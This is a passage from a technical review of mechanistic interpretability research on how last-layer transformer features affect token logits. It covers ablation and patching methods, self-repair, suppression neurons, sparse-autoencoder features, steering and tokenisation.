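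Ablating an autoencoder's feature raises a problem that doesn't arise with neurons. The autoencoder reconstructs an activation vector $x$ only approximately:

$$x = \sum_i a_i\,d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is a fixed bias and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Replacing $x$ with the reconstruction removes $\varepsilon$, which can change the output even before the feature is changed. The GELU-2L autoencoder recovered 87% of the loss, on a scale where 100% means no damage and 0% means as much damage as setting the whole attention output to zero. Kissane and colleagues warn that zeroing the output may be too harsh a baseline, which would inflate such percentages, and they recommend reporting the raw losses too.

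The simplest remedy is to subtract $(a-a')\,d$ from the model's real activation. The error is then the same with and without the feature, so it cancels out of the direct effect.

Even when the error is kept, the dictionary may have divided the activation incorrectly. The GELU-2L dictionary had about 16,000 features for a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Kissane and colleagues expect that features missing from the dictionary show up as combinations of the ones it has. Removing the "board" feature may therefore also remove part of a feature that the dictionary lacks.

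### Swapping activations between prompts

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It usually starts from a pair of prompts that differ in one important respect, such as the Eiffel Tower prompt and the Colosseum prompt. One can do this in either direction:

- Putting the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel run is a resample ablation, and it tests whether the feature's original activation is necessary for " Paris" to win.
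- Putting the Eiffel activation into the Colosseum run tests whether that activation is sufficient to make " Paris" win there.

Researchers often report the second test as a fraction of the logit gap recovered. If $g$ is the gap between the two answers, then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}}-g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where "clean" is the run that supplies the activation and "corrupted" is the run that receives it. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the whole gap.

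*We found an neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) used this test to study how GPT-2 Large chooses between " a" and " an". Miller and Neo patched each neuron of the layer 31 MLP separately. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the gap, while patching the entire layer recovered 49%, so the thousands of other neurons in that layer made little net difference. In a large collection of text, neuron 892 activated most strongly where the next token was " an".

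Recovering half of the gap is a large effect for one neuron, but it may not be enough to change the predicted word. If " an" leads " a" by 2 logits in the clean run and trails it by 2 in the corrupted run, recovering half of the gap produces a tie. If " an" instead trails by 4 in the corrupted run, " a" still leads by 1 after the same recovery.

The "an" neuron is in layer 31 of GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, so four more blocks follow it. Those blocks can amplify or reduce the neuron's effect, and the 50% figure includes those changes. Measuring how much of the effect reaches the unembedding directly would require patching that path alone.

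For a feature in the last MLP, patching in the two directions gives almost the same information. No later layer can respond to the change, so swapping the activation moves the gap by the same amount both ways, apart from the difference in scale between the two runs. Suppose " Paris" leads by 3 on the Eiffel prompt and trails by 4 on the Colosseum prompt, and the swap moves the gap by 3.5. The feature is then necessary for " Paris" to win on the first prompt but not sufficient on the second, just because 3.5 lies between 3 and 4. Earlier in the network, necessity and sufficiency can differ for more complicated reasons, because a feature may work only in combination with others.

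### Patching a single path

Activation patching changes the input to every later component, while path patching changes it along only one route through the model. For example, to measure a middle layer's direct effect, the experimenter passes the layer's altered output to the unembedding and its original output to all later blocks.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used the method on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 32. They measured its performance as the total probability of the two-digit numbers above the start year minus the total probability of the rest. This difference averaged 81.7%. For the altered input, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally favours years after 1732 should then favour years after 1701.

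Each MLP's direct path to the logits and its paths through later MLPs were patched separately. The table gives the resulting drop in performance. GPT-2 Small has twelve MLPs, numbered from 0, so MLP 11 is the last.

| Component | Direct path patched | Paths through later MLPs patched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | Its only path | None exist |

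A logit-lens reading would have been a poor guide to what MLP 8 does, because MLP 8 acts mainly through later MLPs. It is a much better guide to MLP 10. For MLP 11, path patching and ordinary activation patching are the same experiment.

Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct paths of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons one by one and found that most of the neurons hardly mattered. They multiplied the output vectors of only the most important neurons by the unembedding to see which years each one promoted. Patching first makes these readings more trustworthy, because it had already shown that the neurons affect the answer directly.

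No single neuron computed "greater than". A neuron's output vector fixes which years it raises and which it lowers, and its activation only scales this pattern, but the right pattern depends on the start year. The summed outputs of the top ten neurons roughly favoured the later years, and Hanna and colleagues report that path patching confirms this. They saw the computation split across neurons in the other MLPs too. More generally, a last-layer feature can be an essential part of a correct prediction even if the tokens it favours look unhelpful on their own.

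They also tested the whole circuit they had found, a handful of attention heads and MLPs 8 to 11. Performance was still 72.7% when only the circuit's paths received the real prompt and everything else received the 01 version, so the circuit was nearly sufficient. Reversing the inputs lowered performance to −36.6%, so the circuit was also necessary.

Path patching doesn't automatically hold the normalisation scale fixed. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that swaps one component's output within the sum that the next component receives, before that component normalises its input. If the next component is the unembedding, the model recomputes the final scale, so the "direct effect" includes the norm-mediated effect, unlike in DLA.

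### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues compared the two kinds of effect in Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. They gave it multiple-choice questions and studied how it produced the letter of the right answer. For each attention head and MLP, they calculated its direct effect on the correct letter's logit minus its average effect on the logits of all four letters. Subtracting this average removes any contribution that only makes the model answer with a letter. Over 128 prompts, 45 components accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect.

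Lieberum and colleagues then patched these 45 components one at a time to measure their total effects, which correlated only loosely with the direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. They suggest that later parts of the model may reduce logits that are too high, but also that the difference may be a side effect of mixing activations from two prompts or of holding the scale fixed in the direct calculation.

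The total effect of a head in layer 24 was large compared with its direct effect. The head moves information about the correct answer to the final position, where later heads use it to find the matching letter. Ranking components by direct effect would therefore understate this head's importance and overstate that of the two components with the largest direct effects.

For a feature in the last MLP, only the scale can make the two effects differ. Lieberum and colleagues usually found that the scale changed little, but they warn that the change may not be small when someone zero-ablates components in the last few layers, because those layers contribute most of the final state's length.

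### Self-repair

More generally, ablations can underestimate a component because later components may make up for its absence. McGrath and colleagues call one form of this the Hydra effect. When they ablated an attention layer that had been raising the top token's logit, a later attention layer often began to raise it more. Late MLPs that had been lowering that logit also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

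Earlier researchers suspected that dropout taught models to compensate like this. But the Chinchilla-type model in this experiment was trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

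If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3. Experiments have found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and extremely variable, even for the same head. It could be almost absent on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another.

Some of this repair came from neurons in the last MLP. Before the ablation, these neurons lowered the logit that the head raised, and afterwards they lowered it less. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. So last-layer neurons sometimes offset what earlier components wrote, as suggested in the discussion of erasure. The neurons that do this are hard to identify from a few prompts, though. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest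 compensators on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

More surprisingly, removing a head in the last layer often changed the logit by less than the head's direct effect. Pythia models use parallel blocks, so no attention or MLP sublayer receives a last-layer head's output, and only the final normalisation could have caused the difference. Rushing and Nanda derive the same formula for the total effect as above. If removing the head makes the final state shorter, $s/s'$ is greater than 1 and everything that remains in the state has a larger effect on the logit.

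Among the 2% of tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, this ratio exceeded 1 on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been contributing to it. Selecting tokens this way probably makes the effect look stronger than usual. Where a head strongly supports the correct token, other components are likely to support it too, so the head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the state and removing it shortens the state more.

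Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the self-repair, a different quantity, but the measurement they explain uses the direct effect. They had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get an average. They advise treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

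Like the 49% that Baroni and colleagues measured, it is also a figure for single logits, so it may overstate the effect on the choice between tokens. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, measured from the vocabulary average, and it leads its closest rival by 2. A last-layer head contributes 0.5 to both the logit and the lead, and removing it makes $s/s'$ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by

$$0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$$

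so the scale seems to have repaired more than half of the damage. But the lead falls from 2 to $1.02 \times 1.5 = 1.53$, which is almost the full 0.5.

Calling this "repair" is also a little misleading, because no part of the model has detected a problem. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were compensating deliberately, but later concluded that at least the part due to normalisation was a side effect of how ablation changes the length of the state. They warn that ablation can produce combinations of activations that no real input would, and that models may then behave erratically. They suggest freezing the normalisation scale, patching only particular paths or avoiding zero ablation.

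This warning matters less for a feature in the last MLP, because no trained block has to process the unusual state.

### Redundant features and a newer test

A last-layer feature can seem unimportant even if nothing compensates for its removal. Suppose the logit for " Paris" leads by 3 and three features in the last MLP each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves " Paris" ahead by 1, so ablating them separately would make each seem unimportant. Removing any two puts " Paris" behind by 1. The features together give " Paris" more support than it needs to lead, and none of them changes when another is removed, so this isn't self-repair. Testing features in groups can reveal effects that single ablations miss.

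Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, do this for neurons. For a set of neurons $C$, they use mean ablation on all the other neurons and measure the remaining logit gap $m(C)$ between two answers. They then calculate

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the gap when they ablate everything. A value of 1 means that the set is sufficient to reproduce the gap. A second score, which they call completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the set itself and keeps the rest. It should be 0 if the set contains everything the gap depends on, including any redundant neurons.

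One study tested how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "has" and "have", after openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". It ranked neurons by an estimate of each one's effect on the choice. At the last position before the verb, four of the ten highest-ranked neurons were in the last layer. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both of the study's measures.

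The researchers' most direct test of late neurons used the instruction-tuned version of the model and the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They picked 23 of the neurons that contributed most and sorted them into groups with apparent roles, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". The "say Austin" group consisted of two neurons in the last layer and one in the layer before. Multiplying the activations of these three neurons by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer, as did doing the same to every other group except the one for the concept of a state.

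Arora and colleagues show that a very small group of late neurons can control which token ranks first in a fairly modern model. The experiment doesn't isolate the last layer, since the third neuron's output passes through the last block. They also allowed factors from −4 to 4, and multiplying by −4 does much more than switch a neuron off. So the test shows that large enough changes to these neurons can change the answer. Testing whether the model would have answered "Austin" without them would require an ordinary ablation of the same three neurons.

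### A protocol for one last-layer feature

1. Check where the feature is. If it is in the last attention output of a sequential model, or in the state entering the last block, measure the direct path and the total effect separately.
2. Before looking at any results, choose the target token, including the right spelling and spacing, and at least one rival. Collect prompts on which the feature is active at the position that makes the prediction, along with matched prompts that have a different answer.
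3. Compute the feature's direct contribution to the gap between target and rival. Compare it with the whole gap.
4. Subtract the feature's write from the model's real final state, leaving any autoencoder error in place. Recompute the scale, and report the direct and norm-mediated effects separately.
5. Repeat this with the feature's mean activation and with its activation on the matched prompts. If the effect is large only with zero ablation, the feature probably supports a whole class of answers.
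6. Record how often the top token changes and by how much the probabilities move. Run the same test on random features with writes of similar length, as Tighidet and colleagues did with random sets of neurons.
7. Add the feature to the matched prompts at its original strength, to see whether it is sufficient to produce the target there.
8. Remove it together with other last-layer features that raise the same token, in case they are redundant.
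9. If the claim is about what the model writes, generate text with and without the feature. Under sampling, generate many texts for each prompt.

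## Whether late features choose the token or only express the choice

Suppose a last-MLP feature passes every step of this protocol, and removing it at "of" puts " Rome" ahead of " Paris". Two people could accept this result but disagree about what it means. One might say the feature explains little because it only expresses a choice that earlier layers had already made. The other might say the feature is a real cause because changing it changes the output, and because late layers reweight candidates, sharpen the distribution and suppress tokens as well as passing on earlier results.

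### A cause whose value something else fixed

Let $U$ be 1 if earlier attention brought "Paris" to the last position and 0 if it brought "Rome". Let $M$ be the activation of a last-MLP feature, and $G$ the logit of " Paris" minus the logit of " Rome". A simple two-step chain is

$$M = 4U, \qquad G = M - 2$$

The upstream event $U$ determines $M$, so $M$ adds no information about the gap $G$ once $U$ is known. But setting $M$ to 0 while leaving $U$ at 1 moves the gap from 2 to −2. $M$ is therefore a cause of the gap, and so is $U$, which acts through $M$. The prompt and the weights determine every activation in a transformer, so if a feature with an earlier cause could not itself be a cause, nothing inside the network could be one.

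Late features can have a causal effect on the logits even when earlier layers have already chosen the token. Suppose " Paris" leads " Rome" by 1 logit before the last MLP adds its output. An amplifying neuron might respond to whichever city leads and add 2 to its logit, which widens the lead to 3. An overriding neuron might instead respond to a clue that the question is about Italy and lower the " Paris" logit by 2, which puts " Rome" ahead by 1. Earlier activity determines both neurons' activations, and each neuron shifts the gap by 2, but only the overriding neuron changes which city ranks first.

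To tell these cases apart, one can apply the logit lens to the state just before the last MLP adds its output. This gives exactly what the model would output if the last MLP added nothing. If the top token is the same as in the real output, the last MLP as a whole didn't change the greedy choice on that prompt. The amplifying neuron can still affect sampling. If the two cities were the only options, it would reduce the chance of " Rome" from 27% to 5%.

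### How often the last blocks change the leading token

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, took readings of this kind throughout two models, a 24-layer GPT-2 and the 16-layer WikiLM. In 1,579 of 2,000 examples for GPT-2 and 1,184 of 2,000 for WikiLM, an MLP before the last layer moved the token the model finally predicted into first place, where it stayed. They also built a rule that stops WikiLM early when its strongest MLP writes resemble those that usually settle a prediction. The rule saved about three layers on average and chose the same token as the full model 94.1% of the time.

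Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, so a model's prediction often does not depend on a single layer.

Newer figures show that late blocks do sometimes change the answer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the logit lens to the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B on tasks with one-token answers. The paper gives the model's accuracy and, separately for prompts the model answered correctly and incorrectly, the lens's accuracy at its best layer. The table, calculated from these accuracies, shows the percentage of all prompts on which the remaining blocks gained or lost the right answer. It covers the four tasks where the lens was most accurate at layer 23 or 24.

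| Task | Lens right, model wrong | Lens wrong, model right |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,") | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Arithmetic ("2 + 5 =") | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Word changes ("The opposite of hot is") | 3.7 | 14.8 |
| Analogies ("hot is to cold as big is to") | 0.9 | 27.1 |

On 5.9% of the arithmetic prompts, the model was wrong but would have been right if its last few blocks had written nothing, so those blocks clearly replaced one answer with another. The right-hand column is harder to interpret because the last blocks were necessary for those correct answers, but they may only have converted an answer already present in the state into a form the unembedding could read.

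Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to recover the answer from intermediate states. For sequences, it was right 91% of the time at layer 5, while the lens gave no correct answers until layer 18. The network could have learned that "Thursday" follows "Wednesday" and done that step itself, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model had chosen the answer by layer 5 and only expressed it much later.

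Late blocks usually keep the token that already ranked first, but sometimes they replace it, so the evidence supports each view on different prompts. None of these experiments isolates the last MLP, so they don't show how often that MLP alone changes the top token.

### Promotion and suppression by depth

Late layers can also change how strongly the model predicts a token. Geva and colleagues split each MLP's output into the contributions of single neurons and measured how much the ten largest contributions added to a token's logit. In GPT-2, these contributions added an average of 1.3 each to a token that had just become the top prediction and stayed there through the final layer, but only 0.1 to a token that had just lost the top position. They concluded that MLPs work mainly by promoting tokens, and that a token usually loses the top position because other tokens' logits rise.

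GPT-2's last layers, 23 and 24, were an exception. Some of their largest writes strongly lowered the leading token's logit, and neurons that promoted rare tokens accounted for part of this. Geva and colleagues suggest that these neurons pass on the existing prediction without changing its top tokens.

Their analysis treats a positive logit contribution as raising a token's probability and a negative one as lowering it. That isn't strictly correct, because a token whose logit rises by 1 loses probability if the logits of all other tokens rise by 2.

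*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* avoids this problem by measuring the kurtosis and skew of a neuron's effects across the whole vocabulary. Neither statistic changes if every logit shifts by the same amount. High kurtosis means that a few tokens get unusually large effects. A neuron with high kurtosis and positive skew is a prediction neuron, which raises the logits of a small group of related tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. If the skew is negative, it is a suppression neuron, which lowers the logits of such a group. One prediction neuron raises the logits of the numbers from 1700 to 2050, and one suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

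The study compared five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds. Prediction neurons became more common after about the middle of each model, but the balance shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons at the very end. Five Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern. The study therefore revised the earlier conclusion to say that late MLPs build predictions by suppressing tokens as well as promoting them.

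Suppression neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress, which would be surprising if they served to remove wrong answers. A neuron that lowers years, for example, tends to be active just before a year. The study suggests that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons with partly independent errors combine into a better estimate. If the model gives all years together a probability of 90% and a neuron lowers each by 1 logit, the total falls to 77%, but the order among the years stays the same. Such a neuron mainly adjusts how confident the model is that a year comes next. This account is based on the neurons' weights and when they activate, so it still needs a causal test.

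Lad and colleagues hypothesize that language models process text in four stages, the last of which occurs at the end of the network. Early layers combine word pieces into larger units, the next layers build features of the text, later ones combine predictions, and the last layer sharpens the output distribution by removing features no longer needed. Sharpening is only part of what happens near the output, since suppression neurons and entropy neurons can also make the model less confident.

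*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked neurons that recur across separately trained models. Those in layers 10 and 11 persisted most reliably through training, but ablations suggested that those in early layers were especially important for the final predictions. These ablations measure total effects, so a late neuron can still have a larger direct effect than an early one on the tokens it promotes.

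### How many features point at tokens

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason to study sparse-autoencoder features instead. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied each feature's direction by the unembedding, after normalising it, and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. They counted a feature as token-predicting if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

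Averaged over layers, 24.0% of features met all three criteria in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features passed each criterion. An eighth of that layer's features would have passed all three if the criteria had been independent, and half if the criteria had all selected the same features. With looser and stricter cutoffs, the averages ranged from 50% down to 10% in the Gemma models and from 33% down to 7% in Llama.

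The pattern by depth was much more stable. In Llama, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% at the last. In both Gemma models it was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output, so an early feature that recognises the current word can also line up with that word's output row. Llama's matrices are separate, and its early features lined up with the input embeddings instead.

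These autoencoders reconstruct the whole residual stream, not only what the last layer adds, so a feature found in Llama's final state could come from a much earlier layer. The figure of over 50% is the share of final-state features that align with tokens, and it doesn't measure how many token choices the last layer made.

Liu and Deng then set features to zero on the prompts that activated them most. They compared each one with a feature of similar length that was active at the same position but failed all three criteria. Zeroing a token-predicting feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while zeroing the comparison feature changed the same logit by at most 0.13. This comparison favours the token-predicting features, because it measures both effects on a token that only the token-predicting feature was known to promote. The change in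 the whole distribution is a fairer measure, and it was also much larger for the token-predicting features, with a median KL divergence of 0.016 to 0.378, compared with at most 0.005 for the comparison features.

In Llama, larger logit effects didn't always mean larger effects on the output:

| Layer (of 0 to 31) | Median change in the token's logit | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.2 | 0.07 |
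| 22 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| 26 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 4.6 | 0.12 |

In Llama, the logit effect grew by more than half between layers 22 and 30, while the effect on the distribution fell by 60%. Perhaps late features more often promote tokens that are already so far ahead or behind that a change in the logit hardly affects their probability. The effect on the distribution may also fall because later features have fewer blocks through which to affect other tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, both effects were largest at layer 40, the deepest layer tested, so the fall in Llama isn't a general rule.

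### What feeds a "say DAG" feature

Multiplying a feature by the unembedding shows what it promotes but not what activated it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a study from Anthropic, show both in attribution graphs. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that replaces the model's MLPs with more interpretable features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed and add back the transcoder's errors. The input to a feature $t$, before its threshold, is then a sum over earlier features $s$ (along with token embeddings and error terms):

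$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term becomes an edge in the graph. Late layers contain many "say X" features, which promote one token or a few closely related ones. Their incoming edges show what activated them, and their outgoing edges show how they affect the logits.

One graph describes how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for saying the right letter in the right place. These letter features feed a "say DAG" feature and also raise the "DAG" logit directly. When the researchers reversed the sign of each word's features in turn, the features for that word's letter weakened. Reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" features. So the late features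 combined letters from separate words, rather than only repeating a finished answer from a single upstream feature.

For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path raises the logits of sports in general, while another raises "basketball" and lowers "football". Suppressing the starting features of either path strongly reduced the "basketball" logit but had much less effect on the other path. Some of the two paths' contributions are added together only at the unembedding, so there may be no single feature that determines the choice of "basketball".

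Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a similar way. One path computes the last digit, 5, another estimates the sum at about 92, and late features combine these results into 95. Reversing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, which is consistent with adding 9 and 9 in the last place. Reversing those for the final 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit that pattern. Reversing the late feature for sums ending in 95 spread the answer over a wider range of numbers, so this feature helps narrow the candidates.

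Addition takes several steps because a feature applies a threshold to a sum of inputs. If a feature is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, because the second two sums together contain the same four numbers as the first two and so give the same total input. No feature can therefore detect that the sum is 5 directly from the two numbers. More generally, the information needed for an answer can be present early while the answer itself first appears in a late feature.

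The graphs are limited evidence about the last layer. A transcoder feature that reads its input at layer 13 can write to the output of every MLP from that layer to the last, so its place in the graph doesn't show which layer of the original model does the computation. Without prompt-specific corrections, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. The corrections make the outputs match, but they don't guarantee that the mechanism is the same. The interventions also kept attention patterns fixed and reversed features, which is a larger change than removing them.

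### Choosing features and layers for steering

Someone steering a model needs to know what a feature promotes more than what activates it. The usual labels can be misleading about what a feature promotes because they are based on texts that activate it. According to Liu and Deng, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) multiplied a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and used the resulting tokens to improve descriptions written by a language model. Liu and Deng's ablations support this approach, because features selected by their output tokens had much larger effects than other features of similar length.

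Billa asks at which layer steering will work, and predicts this from the share of prompts on which the logit lens gives the right answer at each layer. Each steering vector is the average state on prompts with the target answer minus the average on other prompts. Across 24 matched concepts, the highest share at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how much steering could raise the target's probability in all five models tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards a continent raised its probability by up to 77 percentage points, while concepts such as odd and even numbers hardly responded. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 22 changed answers from "London" to "Paris", but steering at the middle layer had no effect.

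Billa's explanation is that the output responds roughly additively. If $C$ applies the final normalisation and unembedding, and $d$ is the steering vector, then

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

A vector works if $C(d)$ gives the target token a high score. Near the output this is nearly trivial, because states that already decode to " Paris" differ from other states partly along a direction that raises the " Paris" logit. The result is more informative at earlier layers, where later blocks could amplify or erase the added vector.

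Both the predictor and the steering effect also grew with depth. In a separate comparison of layers on the five original tasks, controlling for depth reduced the pooled correlation to 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer significant. When Billa compared concepts with different numbers of answers and prompt formats, the correlation across concepts was only 0.18.

Successful steering shows that an intervention at some layer can determine the token, but this doesn't establish that the model's own features at that layer normally do so. The same limit applies to the result with the trained last-layer vector that promoted "To".

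### Which training signals reach the last layer

Training can create features that don't help with the next token, for example because later positions use them. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the training signal according to how it reaches a state. Let $r_i^k$ be the state after block $k$ at position $i$, and $\mathcal{L}_j$ the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. The superscript sg means that no gradient passes back through $r_i^k$. The three parts are

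$$\text{direct} = \nabla \mathcal{L}_i - \nabla \mathcal{L}_i^{\text{sg}}$$

$$\text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j\neq i}\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}_j - \nabla \mathcal{L}_j^{\text{sg}}\right)$$

$$\text{shared} = \sum_j \nabla \mathcal{L}_j^{\text{sg}}$$

The direct part comes from the next-token prediction at the same position. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the state through attention. The shared part comes from paths that bypass the state but train the same weights, because a transformer uses the same blocks at every position.

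No other position's computation uses the final state $r_i^L$, so blocking the gradient there doesn't change the gradient of any other position's loss. The pre-cached part is therefore zero after the last block under ordinary next-token training. The shared part still matters, because a feature that training develops at positions where it helps will also be active at positions where it doesn't help.

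An early block may write a feature because later positions need it, and the residual stream may carry that feature through to the final state. In this decomposition, the gradient that created the feature counts as shared, because it reached the early block without passing through the final state. Lad and colleagues hypothesize that the last layer removes unneeded features, and these leftovers may be among them.

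Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on a six-layer model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. They called an occupied square useful if changing its colour would change the legal next moves. Linear probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones, and the difference grew with depth. Direct influence was positive for useful squares and indistinguishable from zero for useless ones. The model still learned the useless ones to some extent, through shared and pre-cached signals. This suggests that states increasingly favour information about the next move as they get closer to the output, though the experiment used only one trained model.

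In larger models, retraining is too expensive, so the researchers removed features from a finished model and compared the effects on later predictions with the effect on the next one:

$$Q = \frac{\text{total KL divergence at later predictions}}{\text{KL divergence at the next prediction}}$$

On fixed text, $Q$ is zero for any last-MLP feature that changes the next prediction. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, $Q$ ranged from 0.002 to over 13,000 across 14,565 features. A feature automatically described as "the article 'An'" scored 0.011, so even a feature in the middle of a model can act almost entirely on the next token. Features with very high scores mostly concerned code, where an early definition can affect many later tokens.

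The direct signal also depends on how well earlier layers already predict the token. If the rest of the model gives " Paris" a probability of 99.9% and " Paris" is correct, the gradient is tiny and the last MLP learns almost nothing from that example. If " Paris" and " Rome" are equally likely, the gradient is much larger. Training should therefore favour last-layer features that improve predictions earlier layers leave uncertain, though all layers learn at once and a feature may remain from when the earlier layers were worse. A last-layer feature can reduce the loss by making the correct token the most likely one or by only making its probability more accurate.

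## One word, several tokens: how leading spaces change the logits

The target for the Eiffel prompt has so far been " Paris" with a leading space. "Paris" without the space is a separate token with its own row in the unembedding and its own logit, so "the logit of Paris" is ambiguous. Reading the wrong logit can make it seem that the model doesn't know the answer, or that a feature suppresses it.

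### How a space becomes part of a word

Most tokenisers first cut text into chunks, usually words, and then learn which strings within the chunks should become tokens. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokSuite* that the learning algorithm doesn't merge symbols across chunks, so most tokenisers have no single token for "New York", however common the name is. The tokenisers of GPT-2 and many later models cut before the space, so "the city of Paris" becomes "the", " city", " of" and " Paris".

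Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most widely used algorithm for learning a tokeniser's vocabulary, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. BPE treats a space like any other character, so " Paris", "Paris" and " paris" are three different strings. Each becomes a single token only if it is common enough in the text used to train the tokeniser.

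SentencePiece, the library behind Llama 2's tokeniser, gets a similar result by replacing every space with a marker, "▁", which usually becomes the first character of the next word. By default it also puts a marker at the start of a text. WordPiece, the method used for BERT, instead puts "##" in front of pieces that continue a word.

Words in running text mostly follow a space, so the form with a leading space is more likely to become a single token. The table shows example splits from *Mind the Gap* (2025), *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), *TokSuite*, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026).

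| Text | Tokeniser | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| " D" | Llama 3.1 | One, number 423 |
| "D" | Llama 3.1 | One, number 35 |
| " llama" | Llama 3 | One |
| "llama" | Llama 3 | At least two |
| " 1" | Llama 3.1 | Two: a space and "1" |
| " table" | Llama 2 | One |
| "1337" | GPT-4 | Two: "133" and "7" |

Digits are a special case because no Llama 3.1 token joins a space to a number. To write "Answer: 1", the model has to produce the space after the colon and then the "1" at the next position. A last-layer feature that raises the logit of "1" at the colon therefore acts one position too early to affect the answer.

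Variants of the same word take up a large part of most vocabularies. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) counted tokens that differ from another token only in spacing, capitalisation or a plural "s". These tokens made up 35% of Llama 2's vocabulary, 39% of Gemma 7B's and 43% of GPT-4's.

### Why one final state gives the variants different logits

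Since every token's logit comes from the same final state, two variants get different logits only because their rows differ. As a simplification, one can write a token's row as a sum of parts:

$$w_v \approx m_{\text{word}} + u_{\text{spacing}} + u_{\text{case}} + u_{\text{frequency}}$$

" Paris" and "Paris" share the first part, which distinguishes them from " Rome" and "Rome". They differ in the spacing part, which " Paris" shares with " Rome". Real rows don't split this neatly, but He and colleagues fitted shared directions to them, which is a more detailed version of the same idea.

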